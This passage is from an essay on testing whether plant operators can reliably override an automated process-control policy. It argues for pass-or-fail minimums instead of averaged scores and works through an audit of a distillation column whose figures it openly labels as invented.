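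Some published proposals already avoid averaging. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* rates the evidence for an agent on four dimensions and uses the lowest rating as the headline. That rating describes how thoroughly someone has tested the claims, not how well the agent performs, but the proposal also sets pass-or-fail minimums so that a good overall result can't hide a critical failure. Ahn would exclude any system that breaches a minimum condition before comparing the remaining options, and forbids marking a condition as satisfied when the data are insufficient.

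The rule should apply to the steps of an override, not mechanically to all ten indicators. Direct evidence that operators catch planted faults during a realistic alarm flood can outweigh a bad alarm count. A poor spread across shifts is a reason to doubt whether the test results describe an ordinary night, but it isn't a failed step. An override is unproven if the plant has never measured one of its steps.

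An obvious objection is that almost every plant would fail. A plant with a 90 per cent chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements would meet all of them only 35 per cent of the time, and one with an 80 per cent chance would do so only 11 per cent of the time. Random error adds to the problem, because the lowest of ten uncertain measurements will usually understate the true value. Managers whose plants fail every year despite improvements may stop paying attention, whereas an average would at least reward progress.

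Random error is a valid concern, and a plant can partly address it by setting the floors beforehand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly advises deciding in advance what observation would establish control. After a narrow failure, the plant can run more tests and pool the results, but it shouldn't keep only the better set. Publishing every indicator beside the verdict would show progress.

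Failure is also less drastic than the rest of the objection assumes. A plant that fails the rule for one danger can keep running, but its safety analysis can't count on the operator for that danger and has to rely on a trip or another safeguard. Widespread failure wouldn't prove the rule absurd either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2022 study in which Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the functions those policies gave them.

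### A year on the column

Every figure in this audit is invented. The column ran for 8,000 hours, and the policy was on for 7,920 of them, a service factor of 99 per cent. Operators overrode it twice, once for five hours and once for three. It was off for the other 72 hours because of computer maintenance and lost measurements. Reviewers judged both overrides right, alarms averaged about one every ten minutes, and the pressure trip never had to act, so a manager could reasonably conclude that the year went well.

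An auditor then asks whether operators would stop the policy from overheating the column when the bottom thermometer reads low. The safety analysis assumes that they fail at most one time in ten. The auditor also gives each result a rough score out of 100 to show the effect of averaging.

| Indicator | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tested switch | Hand control of the steam valve worked in a live test and from an overheated state in the simulator | 100 |
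| Stays in force | Policy never resumed by itself | 100 |
| Independent path | Hand control and pressure gauge do not rely on the thermometer | 100 |
| Time margin | Slowest successful response 16 minutes, MART 20 | 100 |
| Alarm load | At most 6 alarms in ten minutes | 100 |
| Catch rate | 4 of 10 planted thermometer faults | 40 |
| Overrides judged right | 2 of 2 | 100 |
| Practice by hand | 3 of 20 operators in the past year | 15 |
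| Spread | Same operator both times, on the day shift | 50 |
| What followed | One repair; one written explanation demanded | 50 |

Operators missed six out of ten thermometer faults, while the safety analysis allows for one. The average of 75.5 sounds acceptable despite these misses. The 16-minute response time includes only the four operators who caught the fault.

Lack of practice is the other serious weakness. After closing the steam valve, the operator has to keep running the column by hand, because the fallback loop would follow the false reading. Seventeen of the 20 operators haven't done this for more than a year, and six of them never have. The planted-fault sessions didn't test this skill because they ended once the pressure was safe. The two real overrides didn't test it either, because in both the operator dealt with unsteady reflux by switching to the fallback loops.

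If all 20 operators were equally likely to intervene, the same person would make both overrides only one time in 20. That operator may be more skilled. But after the second override, the production manager ordered the policy back on and demanded a written explanation, even though reviewers later found the operator right. The auditor should ask the other 19 whether they had heard about the manager's response. In the planted sessions, day-shift operators caught three of five thermometer faults and night-shift operators caught one of five. A gap at least that large in favour of the day shift would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so it doesn't establish that the shifts differ.

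The conclusion is different for the column's other dangers. Operators caught all ten planted cooling failures, taking at most 10 minutes against a MART of 12. This is promising, but ten passes can't establish a failure rate below one in ten, so the override remains unproven for cooling failures. Operators also caught all ten reflux errors, which only spoil product. Managers had decided beforehand that they could tolerate missing three in ten reflux errors, and ten passes are just enough to support a miss rate within that limit.

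The plant should stop relying on operators to catch the thermometer fault until it can show that they catch it more often. It could install a second thermometer in a separate pocket, with an alarm that sounds when their readings differ. It could also have each of the 20 operators run the column by hand for two hours a year. Those 40 hours would lower the service factor from 99 to 98.5 per cent, so managers who are rewarded for a high service factor would have a reason to cancel the practice.
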